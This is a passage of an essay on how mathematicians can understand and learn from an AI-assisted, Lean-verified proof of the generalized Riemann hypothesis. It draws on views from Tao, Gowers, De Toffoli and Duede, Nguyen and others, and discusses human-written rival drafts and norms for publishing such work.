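Learning from an AI-assisted text about a computer-checked proof carries a further risk, because the check covers only the Lean code and not the text. Torres describes an October 2026 study, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which examined an earlier AI result about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had released a written proof alongside a Lean proof, and the study found that the two did not correspond. Anyone who trusted the written proof because of the Lean check was relying on a check of a different argument. The Riemann proof avoided this problem at first because it had no written version, but every new guide reintroduces the risk. The illustrated guide partly addresses this by linking each step to a fixed version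 of the Lean source, so that readers can compare them.

The conversations that agentic interpretability proposes might teach specialists more than a fixed document, provided they can still explain the proof without the model. Giving a lecture is a rough test of whether they can. On 1 December, the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. It is encouraging that someone could do this eleven days after the release, although a lecture can convey the strategy of a proof without its details.

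### The mathematical community over years

The mathematician Terence Tao had foreseen a case like this. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an August essay based on a July public lecture, warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain. Tao starts with the simple aim of solving as many problems as possible and corrects it repeatedly until it becomes a chain of five stages. Solutions may be wrong, so someone has to verify them. Verified proofs may be incomprehensible, so someone has to explain them. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept the explanation, and finally the result has to enter the textbooks.

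| Stage | The Riemann proof by early December 2026 | Who has to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a proof | Complete | Nobody, if a machine does most of the work |
| Verifying it | Complete | People who can read the formal statement |
| Explaining it | Under way, with a shorter Lean version and partial guides | Whoever writes the explanation |
| Digesting and accepting it | Accepted as true, with the ideas only beginning to spread | Specialists in several fields |
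| Absorbing it into standard theory | Not yet begun | Teachers and, eventually, students |

The chain makes "the community" a more definite observer. At each stage, the understanding has to reach more people with less preparation. Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable, when mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". A student who learns the Riemann hypothesis from a textbook in 2050 will probably not study anything like Alpöge's files, so a 2026 test of those files is weak evidence of what that student will be able to learn.

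Opinions differ on how long people will take to digest the proof. On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them and put this one last. Tao expected digestion to take some time but thought having a human author to ask would help. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler and plans a proper write-up and talks.

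The Riemann hypothesis is also a favorable case because so many people want to understand it. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, and most of them will never draw a large audience. Tao mentions dozens of AI-generated proofs submitted to a website of Erdős problems. Many are probably correct, but no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. A community can preserve knowledge that most of its members lack, but somebody has to acquire it first. The quick response to this proof is therefore poor evidence that explanations of the other results will follow.

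An operator who wanted to use the community as the reference observer would have to release artifacts before knowing whether they pass. Shortening an artifact before release might reduce that risk. Anthropic's staff produced the shorter version with Claude within five days of the release, so the company could have waited about a week and released something about 230 times shorter. Outsiders would then have spent those days on the ideas instead of on handling 175,187 files.

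### Easy to read and hard to learn from

Better writing may not be enough either. Tao finds the grammar and formatting of AI-written proofs almost flawless, but says they often cover trivialities at length and the newest part too briefly. Models will probably improve at this, but a less obvious danger is that the text becomes too smooth. When people write up a proof, they usually leave traces of where they struggled, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction". It shows readers where to slow down and conveys knowledge that nobody states outright. A text becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from" when a model polishes every paragraph equally, because that removes these signals.

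Tao gives the example of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain. He filled its margins with frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later sought them out.

This is one great mathematician's recollection, so it can't show that most readers learn more from difficult texts. Many students who struggle with a bad explanation never understand it. Tao's recollection does fit the circuit trial, where people learned no more from highly rated explanations than from studying alone. It also implies that the reader matters, since the difficulty that helped Tao learn might have stopped a weaker student. Asking specialists to prove something new after reading a polished proof would show whether the polish had reduced what they learned.

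Experts grade AI proofs for their writing as well as their correctness. Tao describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. The systems used models that were public in May 2026. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that referees considered essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. So AI systems can satisfy an expert referee on problems of this size, but these results don't show whether the referees learned anything. The problems also probably needed far shorter proofs than the Riemann hypothesis, since somebody had already solved each one.

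### A human-written manuscript from the same day

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft, written without AI, in which the mathematician Alessandro Masullo also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), another Chinese report, says that Masullo had worked on the draft for 12 years and that the plan had been to refine it for another year before publication.

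The draft has not held up so far. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said these would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof. Number 10's *Dueling Proofs and the Pace of Real Peer Review* (2026), a blog post of 23 November, reports that Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford who had been reading the manuscript for months, described it as "undergoing major revision".

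Computers could check Alpöge's proof, but people couldn't read it. Masullo's was readable enough that people, at least with AI, found problems in it overnight, and those problems leave the claim unproved. APPSO reports that its first six chapters, more than 300 pages, mostly develop an approach from John Tate's doctoral thesis, and that the opening section presents the thesis as an exercise. A number theory student could still learn to solve new problems from those chapters, even if the later argument never works.

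A filter that scored only learnability might therefore have preferred an unproved argument to a correct one, which is a reason to test for correctness separately, and first. The comparison is not a fair test of whether people write more readable proofs than machines, because Masullo had 12 years and a patient expert reader, whereas Alpöge's note dates the work with Claude from 6 October to 16 November.

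### Whether a proof has to be understood

Some philosophers and mathematicians deny that a result like Alpöge's is a full solution. In *After Math*, a response to OpenAI's result on fluid flow, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and build on. An enormous logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, because nobody could produce it without first understanding some of the ideas that made the theorem true. Now a machine can supply a logical proof without an intelligible one, and De Toffoli and Duede hold that a genuine solution needs both.

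When people wrote all the proofs, at least the author could follow each proof's main ideas, so nobody had to make this a condition of publication. An operator choosing an observer now has to decide whether to require that at least one person can follow them.

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) adds an argument about trust. A proof is special because readers can, in principle, go through it themselves and need not take anyone's word for it. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because the proof passed Lean's check is relying on a kind of testimony. Supporters of formal proof can reply that anybody may rerun the check, and that the compact edition compiles on an ordinary computer in an hour or two. That is a good answer to doubts about whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know why it is true.

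Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, takes the other side in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's output, and that this work may force them to decide what is worth understanding. He also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", because a true result can be useful before anyone can explain it.

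The Riemann hypothesis supports this last claim better than most results would, because so much work already depended on it. But the comparison with finite groups is imperfect. Different people understood different parts of that classification from the beginning because they had written them, whereas mathematicians have to create that shared understanding of the Riemann proof after it already exists.

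Nguyen was responding to a letter that 25 Fields medalists published on 11 September 2026, which gathered more than 7,200 signatures within five days. The letter came ten weeks before the Riemann proof, so it is about AI mathematics in general. The medalists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground". M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent, agrees that understanding matters more than results but objects that mathematicians' own institutions have long rewarded output.

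Timothy Gowers, who also holds the medal, agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers did not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. An operator faces a similar choice between these aims when setting the test. The learning gain counts solved problems, which suits the second group. Someone from the first group might gain a new way of seeing a subject from a proof but score no higher for years.

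Gowers does accept the letter's point that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about age 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. He failed, but the attempt made a later topic at school much easier to understand. Tao (2026) raised a similar concern on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its result on fluid flow. He feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil that problem as a source of further advances.

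If so, measuring the learning gain from the solution to a famous problem requires an unusual baseline, because mathematicians without the solution would have kept working on the problem and learning from their failures. Nobody can observe that baseline for the Riemann hypothesis any more, and after 167 years it is hard to guess how much further attempts would have taught. For a younger problem, the lessons lost from those attempts could outweigh what people learn from a proof they can barely read.

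The mood among mathematicians is less bitter than this dispute may suggest. In *The Future of Mathematics*, written before the Riemann proof, Avigad (2026) finds the responses on mathematical blogs generally positive and encouraging.

### For whom authors should explain

Existing guidance on publishing AI-assisted mathematics mostly assumes expert readers. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, asks authors to disclose their tools and to make peer review easier by providing complete references and, where feasible, formal proofs. Alpöge disclosed the use of Claude and supplied a formal proof, but gave peers who wanted to review the ideas almost nothing to read. In *This is normal bad work*, a critique of OpenAI's preprints, Huiberts (2026) states a more specific duty: authors must at least explain what they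 did, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. In an archive where most of the code rebuilds known theory, that information would save readers more time than almost anything else.

Tao proposes a stricter rule, under which authors should not publish a result unless they can show they can give a clear, correct, properly attributed talk on it at expert level. Tao considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. The rule makes the author the first reference observer and an audience of experts the second. The test needs only one speaker and one afternoon, and questions from the audience would expose a speaker who had only memorized a summary.

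Alpöge would have failed this test in November, by his own account of what he had mastered. Applied strictly, the rule would have kept the proof out of the journals. If it had also covered the Lean files, outsiders could not have started on the guides that may eventually help somebody pass. An operator could avoid this by releasing the files as a verified but unexplained result, and reserving the label "finished proof" and the credit for it for a version that someone can teach.
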